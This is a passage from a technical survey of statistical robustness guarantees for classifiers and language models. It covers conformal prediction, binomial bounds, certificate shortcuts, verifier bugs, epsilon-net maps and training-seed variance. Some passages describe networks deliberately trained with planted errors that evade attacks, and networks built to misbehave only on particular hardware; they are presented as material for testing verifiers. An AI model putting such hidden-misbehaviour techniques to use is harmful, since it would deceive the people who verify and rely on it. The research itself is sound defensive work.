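*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) includes an algorithm called Small-Sample Beta Correction, which takes a target miss rate, a failure probability and a calibration size and returns the adjusted rank. If the split is too small for any rank to work, it returns "Infeasible". The guarantee can also cover a finite batch of future examples instead of an endless stream. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead calculates how many calibration examples a desired guarantee requires. For the unadjusted 90% rule to drop below 89% in at most 5% of splits, the engineer would need about 2,500 images.

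### Conformal prediction with pass/fail scores

The Clopper-Pearson bound and the adjusted rank both come from the same binomial tail, but they compute different quantities. An engineer who has chosen a perturbation size uses Clopper-Pearson to bound the violation rate from the data. If she has chosen a violation rate instead, she uses the adjusted rank to find the perturbation size.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that three papers on the safety of robots and control systems misinterpreted a conformal guarantee. In those papers, researchers scored each simulated run as safe or unsafe, applied split-conditional conformal prediction to the scores, and read the result as a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. With pass/fail scores, the method returns a set of predicted outcomes for the next run,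 containing either only "safe" or both "safe" and "unsafe". Its guarantee is about how often that set contains the actual outcome.

Their counterexample has only two calibration runs. The method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. Suppose half of all runs are unsafe and the chosen tolerance is 40%. The theorem then guarantees, with a probability of at least 16% (0.4 squared), a prediction that is right at least 60% of the time. This holds because both calibration runs are unsafe in 25% of cases, and the prediction "safe or unsafe" is always right. In the other 75%, the prediction is "safe", which is right only half the time. So the method meets its guarantee entirely through predictions that contain no information. A researcher who saw one safe and one unsafe run might report that at most 40% of runs are unsafe, with 16% confidence. But the interval from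 0 to 40% is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't contain the true rate of 50% for any draw of the data.

One of the three papers also claimed that the method reduces to Clopper-Pearson when scores are pass/fail. Coppola and Mazo reject that claim and recommend classical binomial intervals for this kind of problem, though they leave open whether another version of conformal prediction could work.

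The theorem does support a more limited statement. If the true rate is above the tolerance, the prediction "safe" is a failure of the guarantee, so it has probability at most δ. Suppose a researcher fixes the tolerance in advance, reports that the rate is within it if the prediction is "safe", and otherwise reports nothing. She will be wrong with probability at most δ. Repeating this for every possible tolerance leads back to the Clopper-Pearson bound, which the engineer can compute directly from her count.

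### Methods without a separate verification split

Conformal methods without a separate verification split often lose the split-conditional guarantee. CV+ keeps a weaker one, but the jackknife+ has none without further assumptions, and Bian and Barber prove that the same is true of full conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. For every candidate answer to a new input, it adds the input and that answer to the data, retrains the model, and keeps the answer if its error isn't unusually large. Its marginal guarantee is as good as a single split's, and its intervals are usually narrower. But Bian and Barber show that for any data distribution in which no single input has positive probability, some learning algorithm makes full conformal prediction miss almost every future answer on at least a fraction α − 6√(ln n / n) of datasets.

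With α = 10%, this expression is above zero only when there are more than about 38,000 examples, and it is 7.8% for a million. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that full conformal prediction is unreliable for ordinary learning algorithms or small datasets.

The difference arises because the errors on the engineer's verification images are independent once she has frozen her model, so the ranked errors settle near their population values as the split grows. In the jackknife+, each example helps to train the models that score the other examples, so the errors depend on one another and may be wrong together. The single-split result also covers randomized training, so the engineer needs no correction for the training seed she used.

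### A two-level certificate for language models

Language models can change their answers when only the formatting of a prompt changes, for instance from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* covers such changes by combining a certificate for single prompts with a bound computed from held-out data.

The single-prompt certificate uses the margin, which is the distance between the model's internal representation of a prompt and the boundary where its answer would change. If the margin of a correctly answered prompt exceeds the average shift that perturbations cause, plus an allowance for variation around that average, the prompt earns a certificate: a random perturbation leaves the answer correct with probability at least 1 − φ. The second level counts how many of m held-out prompts earn one. If s do, then with probability at least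 1 − δ over the draw of those prompts, the model answers a new, randomly perturbed prompt correctly with probability at least

(1 − φ) · (s/m − √(ln(2/δ) / 2m))

or zero if the bracket is negative. The subtracted term is Hoeffding's margin, with a 2 in the logarithm because this version allows for errors in both directions.

In one task, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 had to choose a title for a five-sentence story. After a correction for the shift that reformatting causes, 94.3% of prompts earned a certificate. With φ = 10% and δ = 5%, the paper reports a guarantee of 70.2%. That figure corresponds to 66 certified prompts out of 70:

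0.9 × (0.943 − 0.162) = 0.702

The paper assigns this step to a hold-out portion of 30 prompts, but the same share of 30 prompts would give only 62.5%. The reported number is consistent with using the size of the test portion instead.

The model answered every reformatted prompt correctly, so the guarantee is far below its observed performance. Much of the gap comes from Hoeffding's margin of 16 points. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound on the same 66 out of 70 would raise the guarantee to about 79%. The gap was even larger before the correction, when no prompt received a certificate. The guarantee was then zero, although the model's accuracy on reformatted prompts was 92.4%. Across all the reformatting tasks tried with this model, the correction raised the average guarantee from 2.0% to 37.9%.

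These perturbations are random. An adversary who searched for the worst formatting could break a certified prompt, because the certificate leaves up to a tenth of perturbations unprotected.

### A cheap substitute for randomized smoothing

Certificates against an adversary exist for large networks too, but they require a lot of computation. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the more an adversary must change the image to overturn it, and a formula converts the vote share into a certified radius. Certifying a single image this way can take 2,000 passes through the network.

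Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a substitute called ProxC. It adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence on that noisy copy exceeds a threshold. This test alone guarantees nothing, so they choose the threshold with conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction from controlling misses to controlling any bounded loss that falls as a threshold rises.

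The engineer would compute the average loss L̄ on n calibration examples for each threshold λ and take the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · L̄(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. In effect, she counts the unseen example as if it had the worst loss. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α, given exchangeability. For losses that are either 0 or 1, the condition becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, and conformal risk control gives the same threshold as the ranking argument.

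In ProxC, the loss is 1 when the fast test approves an image that randomized smoothing did not certify. Zargarbashi and colleagues run randomized smoothing once on each of 200 to 500 unlabeled calibration images, then use only the fast test to certify new ones. Because an adversary may have altered the new images, they calibrate to a stricter level than α. Their formula gives a level of about 2.7% for perturbations of size 0.14 and 0.4% for size 0.5, when α is 5% and the noise is at their usual level.

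On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 network and perturbations of size 0.14, the results were as follows.

| Method | Images certified | False approvals | Passes to certify | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | none counted | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

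The speedups in the last two columns differ widely because ProxC still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to decide the label. It is 1,950 times faster for certification alone and 39 times faster overall. The combined method certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than randomized smoothing alone, and these extra images are the false approvals.

The savings come with greater drawbacks for larger perturbations. At size 0.5, ProxC certified 29% of images and randomized smoothing certified 55%. At size 0.75, the stricter level would be about 0.08%. Even with no errors, (errors + 1)/(n + 1) is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that level would take about 1,200 calibration images. The standard version has no result at this perturbation size, but a variant that takes more samples during calibration does reach the required level.

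ProxC's guarantee is marginal, so the false-approval rate for a particular calibration set can exceed the target. With a different network (a vision transformer) and no perturbation, the rate was 5.79% against a target of 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute the excess to the calibration set, which is plausible because the rate's standard deviation at that target is about 1 to 1.5 points with 200 to 500 calibration images.

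The guarantee also limits false approvals as a share of all images, not of approved images. At size 0.14, 56.11% of images were approved and 2.29% were falsely approved, so about 4% of approvals were false. In an experiment on classifying news articles, with up to five inserted tokens, ProxC approved only 4.5% of articles, and the reported false-approval rate was 3.3%. That rate is within the 5% target, but if both figures describe the same articles, the compute-intensive certificate did not support nearly three quarters of the approvals. A user who acts only on approved inputs needs a bound on the error rate among those inputs.

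### How small a verification split can be

Below a certain size, a verification split can't support a given tolerance even if every image passes. The table shows the smallest number of images that can, with δ = 5% where a failure probability applies.

| Tolerance | Marginal conformal threshold | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson, best of 20 candidates | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 57 | 150 |
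| 5% | 19 | 59 | 117 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 | 1,497,867 |

The marginal column requires the fewest images because its guarantee is the weakest. With 20 images and a tolerance of 10%, for instance, the engineer can report a radius that works on average over splits, but she can't justify one for her own split. The column for 20 candidates uses δ/20 to account for choosing among them.

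These minimums assume no violations. A single violation raises the requirement for a 1% tolerance from 299 images to 473. If the classifier's true violation rate is about half the tolerance, she should plan for considerably more. For example, six violations in 1,200 images, a rate of 0.5%, give a bound just under 1%.

Balaji studied this question for language models that solve math problems by writing out their reasoning. A separate signal, such as the model's own confidence, scores each solution, and the user accepts solutions that score above a threshold. The goal is to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted solutions below a target α, with failure probability δ. Seven models produced about 37,000 solutions, but each model had only 67 to 158 problems for calibration, which is realistic when an expert must grade every answer by hand.

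Only accepted solutions count toward the minimum. With α and δ both at 10% and 20 candidate thresholds, the user needs 51 accepted solutions with no errors. With α at 5%, the user needs 104, and four of the seven calibration sets were smaller than that. If 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong and the target is 10%, the user needs about 195. As a result, the standard procedure often returned no threshold. When the target was three quarters of the model's overall error rate, the procedure produced a certificate in only about 10% of calibration draws on average.

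Rarely issued certificates can also be false with probability well above δ. The guarantee limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all draws, including those where it issues none. If it issues one with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as δ/P. Balaji simulated a case with a 22% error rate, 78 calibration problems and a target of half the error rate. The procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were false. Fewer than 0.3% of all draws produced a false certificate, so the 10% guarantee was easily met. The errors were mostly mild. In seven of the eight simulated settings, the median true error rate among false certificates exceeded the target by 4–12%.

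The engineer can have the same problem with a simple count. Suppose she has 300 images and will publish her bound only if it is below 1%, which requires zero violations. If the true rate is 2%, she will see zero violations in about one of every 430 splits, and every bound she publishes will be false. She should report the bound even if it is 1% or higher, or say in advance how likely she is to publish one.

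Part of the shortage comes from dividing δ among 20 thresholds. Balaji addresses this with fixed-sequence testing, setting the thresholds from the training data and starting at one that accepts enough solutions for a certificate to be possible. At the target of three quarters of the error rate, this raised the average share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16%, and the share of draws that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%.

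Beyond that, the user needs more data or a better signal. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and the same relative target. With a signal that ranks a correct solution above a wrong one 76% of the time, the improved procedure needed about 200 problems to issue a certificate in most draws and about 500 to accept half of all solutions. With a signal that ranks them correctly 66% of the time, 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half.

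## Bounding robustness at every confidence level at once

Neither the binomial bound nor the adjusted rank accounts for errors in the engineer's radius measurements. If her oracle returns radii that are too large, her guarantee will be too optimistic, no matter how many images she measures.

### Attacks overestimate the radius and verifiers underestimate it

An attack searches for an altered image that changes the model's prediction and reports the distance to the closest one it finds. A closer one may exist, so the reported radius is either right or too large. Blohm and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to weaken the current prediction. On CIFAR-10 they allowed up to 500 steps of a tenth of a brightness level each. The guarantee covers only prediction changes that this attack would find with these settings.

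A verifier errs in the other direction and may report a radius that is too small. Most of the PAG verifier runs use auto_LiRPA, which calculates limits on the score that each class can reach across all images within some distance of the original. If no other class can overtake the predicted one within those limits, the image is robust at that distance. A binary search then finds the largest distance that passes. The limits are often looser than necessary, so the verifier may fail to certify an image that is robust. Because the reported radius never exceeds the true one, a guarantee computed from these radii also holds for the true radii, whatever attack an adversary uses.

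Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, show how much an attack can miss. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points near certain inputs and to resist attacks otherwise. In 206 cases, neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, nor AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, found the planted error. The planted points are a very small target. In the two networks examined more closely, they lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly. Ordinary networks may have far fewer such errors, since these were planted on purpose, but an engineer who has only run an attack can't tell whether theirs does.

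### When a verifier is wrong

Those networks were meant mainly for testing verifiers. A verifier that certifies any of the 206 inputs must contain a mistake, and three well-known verifiers certified some of them. On two networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified all ten affected inputs in one of their modes. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 19 of 20 inputs on vision-transformer networks.

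Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling error to auto_LiRPA, which both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. A pooling layer averages the values in a small window and then moves the window along. auto_LiRPA's code was written as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong limits, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have since fixed the error. It could not have affected the fully connected network in the PAG experiments, which has no pooling layers, but it shows that a verifier based on correct mathematics can still give wrong results because of a bug in its code.

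Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model computation with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing may therefore fail for the program that runs.

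Software verifiers, which analyze the program itself, can account for rounding. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code whose correct verdicts they had established. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They did best on single layers and solved few whole networks. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which would only make a measured radius too small. Only one tool declared unsafe code safe, in ten cases, and such a mistake could invalidate a robustness guarantee.

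How much rounding matters depends on how the network was made. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. Murray found certified inputs whose predictions flipped, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search of the certified test images found no flips in three normally trained networks.

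Murray then altered the weights, adding a huge constant inside each network and subtracting its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual perturbation size. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 7.9%. Rounding at ordinary perturbation sizes is therefore a concern mainly for engineers who download a network from a stranger rather than train their own. Murray also provides a certifier that adds a bound on the rounding error and still takes only milliseconds per image. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can build a network that misbehaves only on particular hardware or software, which a proof that assumes exact arithmetic won't reveal.

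### From images to points in a plane

Now suppose the engineer trusts her oracle. So far she has bounded one violation rate for all images together. Classifiers tend to be more robust where they are more confident, so she could say more about a new image with a separate radius for each level of confidence, which PAG robustness provides.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Blohm and colleagues measure its confidence with the softmax function:

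confidence = exp(highest score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

They then reduce each image to two numbers, its radius and its confidence, so every image becomes a point in a plane, however many pixels it has. The sample size they need therefore doesn't depend on the size of the images, the number of classes or how the network was trained.

Picture the plane with confidence increasing to the right and radius increasing upward. The engineer would like to claim that images with confidence of at least κ have a radius of at least r. The counterexamples to this claim fill a corner at the lower right:

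R(r, κ) = all points with radius < r and confidence ≥ κ

If she fixes r and κ before looking at the data, the zero-violation formula gives the number of images, s, that must all fall outside the corner to show that its probability is below ε:

s ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, that is about 53,000 images.

But she doesn't know in advance which corners will be empty. She wants to plot her points first and then pick the largest empty corner at each confidence level. She would again be choosing on the verification split, but now from infinitely many candidates, so she can't divide δ by their number.

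### Nets that catch every likely corner

Even infinitely many corners can pick out only a limited number of different subsets of a finite set of points. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how limited the family of corners is in this respect. A family of regions shatters a set of points if, for every subset, some region contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

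The VC dimension of corners is 2. For example, one image might have confidence 0.6 and radius 0.02, and another confidence 0.9 and radius 0.08. The corner with r = 0.05 and κ = 0.5 contains only the first, and the corner with r = 0.1 and κ = 0.8 contains only the second. Other corners contain both or neither, so corners shatter these two points.

These corners can't shatter any set of three points. Among the three, choose one with the lowest confidence and one with the largest radius. Any remaining point is at least as confident as the first and has a radius no larger than the second, so no corner can contain the chosen points and leave it out. Blohm proves more generally that regions defined by k such thresholds, one for each measurement, have VC dimension k.

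An ε-net is a finite set of points with at least one point in every corner of probability ε or more. If the engineer's sample is an ε-net, then any corner that contains no sample points has probability below ε. This holds no matter how many corners she checks or in what order.

A large enough random sample is very likely to be an ε-net. If a sample of s points misses some corner of probability at least ε, a second sample of the same size will have at least εs/2 points in that corner with probability at least 1 − exp(−εs/8). If we then pool the 2s points and divide them at random into two halves, the first half misses the corner only if all of the corner's points, at least εs/2 of them, land in the second half. The chance of this is at most 2^(−εs/2).

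This calculation is for one corner. A result called the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of different groups that a family with VC dimension d can pick out of 2s points, and the proof uses (2s)ᵈ as an upper limit. Multiplying by this number covers all corners at once. The chance that the sample is not an ε-net is therefore at most

(2s)ᵈ · 2^(−εs/2) / (1 − exp(−εs/8))

Setting this to at most δ and solving for the s in the exponent gives the inequality that Blohm and colleagues use:

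s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) · [ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−εs/8))]

Because s appears on both sides, a computer has to search for the smallest value of s that works. With d = 2 and δ = 0.005, that value is 989,534 images for ε = 0.0001 and 31,635 for ε = 0.0025. Blohm and colleagues used the larger sample with PGD and the smaller one with auto_LiRPA, which takes longer per image.

Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.0005, increases the larger sample size by only 7%, to about 1.06 million. Halving ε slightly more than doubles the sample size.

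### What the larger sample buys

The sample of 989,534 is nearly 19 times the 53,000 that suffice for a single corner. The larger sample lets the engineer look at the data before choosing a corner, and her conclusion covers every combination of radius and confidence.

The factor of 19 is the product of two smaller factors. The first comes from allowing for about 3.9 trillion groups. If she could simply divide δ by that number in the zero-violation formula, the requirement would rise about 6.5-fold. The second factor, about 2.9, comes from the proof's use of an imaginary second sample.

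She needs fewer held-out images if she fixes some confidence levels in advance. At one fixed level, she can take the smallest radius among the images that reach it, and the zero-violation formula still applies even though she reads the radius off the data. With 20 fixed levels, she divides δ by 20. The table compares the options at ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005.

| What the sample must support | Images needed |
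|---|---|
| One corner fixed in advance | 53,000 |
| 20 fixed confidence levels, radii chosen from the data | 83,000 |
| Every corner at once, by an ε-net | 989,534 |
| An estimate of every corner's probability, accurate to within ε | 1.35 billion |

For confidence levels between two of the 20, she uses the radius for the next lower one. This makes the result coarser but keeps it valid. If 20 levels are enough for her purpose, the ε-net is an inefficient way to get them.

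The last row uses an inequality that Blohm quotes for estimating a joint distribution. An estimate gives the probability of each corner, whereas an ε-net only shows that the empty corners are unlikely. The number of images required grows roughly as 1/ε² for an estimate and as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, for a net, so an estimate needs far more images when ε is small. The drawback of the net is that it allows no exceptions. If even one of the 989,534 images has high confidence and a tiny radius, the net gives no bound for any corner that contains it, even if such images are extremely rare.

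### From a rare corner to a rate among confident images

An empty corner limits the probability that a future image is both confident and fragile. At very high confidence this says almost nothing. If only one image in 20,000 has confidence above 0.9999, fewer than one image in 10,000 can be both that confident and fragile, even if all the confident ones are fragile. The engineer wants to know what share of the confident images is fragile:

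P(radius < r | confidence ≥ κ) = P(radius < r and confidence ≥ κ) / P(confidence ≥ κ)

The ε-net gives an upper limit on the numerator. She also needs a lower limit on the denominator, so she chooses a minimum share, p_min, and makes claims only about confidence levels exceeded by at least that share of future images.

To find the highest such level, she sorts the s confidence values from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank i, where i is the largest whole number below

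s(1 − p_min) − √(2s(1 − p_min) · ln(2/δ))

δ is the failure probability of the whole procedure. The first term is the rank she would expect, and the second is a safety margin for chance. The resulting value is κ_max. With 989,534 images, p_min = 1% and δ = 1%, κ_max is the 976,416th smallest confidence, so about 1.3% of the sample lies above it. The 0.3 percentage points in excess of p_min come from a cautious approximation. An exact binomial calculation, like the one for the adjusted rank, would leave only about 1.03% of the sample above κ_max.

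Half of δ pays for the ε-net and the other half for this step, which is why 0.005 appeared in the sample sizes above. The PAG theorem combines the two. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for every radius r and every confidence κ up to κ_max. If the sample has no image with confidence of at least κ and radius below r, then

P(radius < r | confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min

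In the PGD experiments this limit was 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. In the auto_LiRPA experiments, with p_min = 5%, it was 0.0025/0.05, or 5%. A user of the classifier should care about these tolerances, which are much larger than ε.

The limit is tightest at low confidence levels. If half of all images reach some level κ, replacing p_min with 0.5 in the same argument gives a limit of 0.02% in the PGD case. The 1% limit applies near κ_max, a level that only about one image in 100 reaches.

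### Building the map by hand

The engineer can now turn her sample into a rule that gives a radius for any confidence. Blohm and colleagues call it the map M:

M(κ) = the smallest radius among sample images with confidence ≥ κ, for κ ≤ κ_max

By construction, every image in the sample with confidence of at least κ has a radius of at least M(κ). The sample therefore contains no counterexamples, so the theorem applies. The map is undefined above κ_max.

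Six invented images are enough to show the procedure, though far too few for a guarantee. Suppose κ_max is 0.95.

| Image | Radius | Confidence | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.55 | New step |
| C | 0.02 | 0.80 | New step |
| B | 0.03 | 0.70 | None: C is more confident and less robust |
| E | 0.05 | 0.95 | New step |
| D | 0.06 | 0.90 | None: E is more confident and less robust |
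| F | 0.08 | 0.99 | None: E already sets the last step |

The table lists the images by increasing radius. Going down it, the engineer adds a step whenever an image is more confident than all the images above it, until she reaches κ_max. The map is a staircase with three steps:

- M = 0.01 for confidence up to 0.55
- M = 0.02 for confidence above 0.55 and up to 0.80
- M = 0.05 for confidence above 0.80 and up to 0.95

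A new image with confidence 0.85 gets a radius of 0.05, and one with confidence 0.75 gets 0.02. The engineer has no radius to report for an image with confidence 0.97.

Images above κ_max still count when she builds the map. If F had a radius of 0.015, that would be the smallest radius among images with confidence of at least 0.60, so the second and third steps would both drop to 0.015. The algorithm printed in the PAG paper skips images above κ_max and would leave those steps at 0.02 and 0.05. This contradicts the paper's definition of M, which implementations should follow.

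The radius that M gives for 0.75 also applies to all images with confidence of 0.75 or more as a group. The violation rate can be higher among images with confidence close to 0.75. With ε = 0.0001, suppose that half of all images reach 0.75 but only one in 1,000 falls between 0.75 and 0.76. Up to a tenth of the images in that band could then be violations without contradicting the theorem.

### How often the map as a whole is wrong

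In use, the engineer will look up each new image at its own confidence. She therefore also needs the probability that a new image's radius is smaller than the value M gives for it. Such an image lies below the staircase, and the area below a staircase with |M| steps is made up of |M| overlapping corners. Each corner is empty and so has probability below ε. Adding these up gives

P(radius < M(confidence)) < |M| · ε

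For the invented map with three steps and ε = 0.0001, the bound would be 0.03%. The maps in the PAG experiments had between 3 and 60 steps. The bound was therefore at most 0.6% with PGD and at most 3.75% with auto_LiRPA, whose maps had up to 15 steps. Both percentages are of all future images, not only the confident ones. Rounding the radii down merges steps, which lowers the bound but makes the map slightly weaker.

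The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction gives a far smaller figure than the 0.6% bound, but only as an average over samples. The new image lies below the old staircase only if it would form a step in a staircase built from it and the s sample images together, and each of these s + 1 images is equally likely to be the new one. If staircases of this size have 60 steps on average, the chance that the new image lies below the old staircase is about 60 in 989,535, or 0.006%. The bound is a hundred times larger because it holds for all but a fraction δ of samples and because its proof is conservative.

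### Fitting a curve instead

A researcher who assumes something about the shape of the distribution can use far fewer images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how the radii of a network's images are distributed. For each of 12 fully connected MNIST networks, they used the correctly classified images among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They searched for each image's radius on a grid of 200 values, using a complete verifier, which always reaches a correct answer given enough time.

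Comparing whole distributions can reveal that the network with the better score at one perturbation size is worse at larger ones. On the training images, one network withstood every perturbation of size 0.012, while another withstood them on 93% of images. At size 0.04, the first withstood them on 49% of images and the second on 66%.

Bosman and colleagues found that the radii for 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. They suggest that one could then judge a network's robustness without measuring many images.

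The potential time saving is large because complete verification is slow, taking about 3.5 hours of processor time per image with their preferred search method. At that rate, one processor core would need nearly 13 years for the 31,635 images of the smaller ε-net, but about two weeks for 100 images.

A fitted curve also lets the engineer estimate violation rates too low for 100 images alone to support. Suppose she fits a log-normal curve with a median radius of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. According to this curve, only 0.1% of images have a radius below 0.0145. Without the curve, if all 100 images pass at that size, she can conclude only that the violation rate is below 3%. She would need 2,995 images, all passing, to lower that bound to 0.1%.

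The curve may be wrong in its lower tail, which matters most for a guarantee and where a small sample has few points. Bosman and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the curve. With 100 images, the test rejects a curve at the usual 5% level only if the gap exceeds about 13 percentage points.

Suppose that 1% of images belong to a fragile group with radii below 0.001 and that the rest follow the fitted curve. A sample of 100 would contain no image from that group 37% of the time, and the test could not then detect the group. The true share of images with a radius below 0.0145 would be 1.1%, eleven times what the curve predicts. Distribution-free bounds avoid this error because they do not extrapolate beyond what the sample supports.

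The same caution applies to their conclusion that the training images are enough for analyzing a network's robustness. They based it on finding no significant difference between the radii of training and test images, but with about 100 images in each group, the statistical test detects only gaps of more than about 19 points. They also left out misclassified images, so the comparison doesn't include the loss of accuracy on new data.

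The log-normal shape does not extend to all networks either. Bosman and colleagues found that it did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks they examined, and that it generally did not fit the convolutional networks, however they were trained. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which used approximate radii, found that some networks seemed to follow a normal distribution instead. An engineer who has trained a classifier to resist attacks therefore has little reason to expect a log-normal curve, but the PAG theorem still applies to the classifier unchanged.

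## What changes from one seed to another

All the bounds so far describe one frozen classifier. If the engineer retrains it with a new seed, the violation rate may be close to the old one or several times as high, and she has to repeat the training and evaluation to learn which is typical. To find out why the results differ, she has to control what changes between repeats.

### Six sources of variance

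| Source | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Which images train the model | Train on different images and measure every classifier on the same verification images |
| Which images verify it | Measure one frozen classifier on several separate sets of images |
| Initial weights | Change only the seed that sets them |
| Data order | Change only the seed that shuffles the training images |
| Hardware | Repeat the training run with every seed fixed |
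| Noise during measurement | Measure the same classifier on the same images with a new sampling seed |

Hardware is a source of variation because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Some training procedures have other sources, such as random changes to the training images.

Many programs have a single seed setting that controls several of these. If the engineer changes it ten times, she sees the total spread from the sources it controls but can't tell which of them caused it. She may also be wrong about what it controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs in each group therefore saw the training examples in the same order, and the reported spread did not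 include variation from data order.

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), each seed determined both the held-out problems and the randomness in training. The set of problems was so small that two of the three seeds held out the same ones. Scores under those two seeds differed by 1.5 points, which must have come from training alone. The third seed, which held out different problems, gave a score 11 points away.

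A source of variation can also have no seed. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a small language model wrote several candidate programs for each of 200 tasks. With the same model and split seed, the chosen programs solved 63 tasks in one run and 71 in another, because nothing fixed the random sampling of candidates. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it solved 51 both times.

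### Changing one source at a time

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changed each source of variation 200 times while holding the others fixed, on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, although many researchers varied only those. Repeating the automated search for good training settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

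The resampling changed both the training and the test examples. On the three classification tasks, the spread roughly matched the binomial spread for a test set of that size. This suggests that much of the spread came from having few test examples rather than from differences between the models.

The variances from separate sources of randomness don't simply add together. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) isolated each source of randomness in training image generators. They scored the generators by FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images.

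| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise that the training method adds at each step | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Hardware only | 0.047 |

The variances (the squares of these figures) for training noise, initial weights and data order add up to 29% more than the variance with everything changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result for a language model. The standard deviation of the model's loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from just five runs, but fixing either source removed little of the spread.

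Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the initial weights made predictions differ between runs as much as changing every source of randomness did, probably because training amplifies small differences. Varying one source alone therefore measures how much spread it can cause by itself, but fixing that source may reduce the total spread by much less.

Hardware differences can start the same process, but in recent work they have had little effect on final scores. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 generators with every seed fixed. The weights of most ended up 5–6% apart, but the generators' scores barely differed. In *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, the variance across eight runs with one fixed seed was less than a tenth of the variance caused by changing that seed. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, avoided the problem by training small game-playing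 agents on one laptop processor, where repeating a seed reproduced the weights exactly. An engineer can check her own setup by repeating a run a few times with the same seed.

### Several splits, several training seeds on each

In a crossed design, the engineer combines every split with every training seed. In an invented example, she makes three splits, trains three classifiers on each, one per seed, and counts each classifier's violations among 1,000 verification images.

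| | Training seed 1 | Training seed 2 | Training seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 39 | 37 | 44 | 40 |
| Split B | 46 | 53 | 51 | 50 |
| Split C | 53 | 60 | 67 | 60 |
| Mean | 46 | 50 | 54 | 50 |

If she had changed one seed that controls everything, she might have seen only the diagonal: 39, 53 and 67. She could not have told whether the images or the training runs were responsible. With the full table she can apply the law of total variance, where K is the number of violations:

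Var(K) = E[Var(K | split)] + Var(E[K | split])

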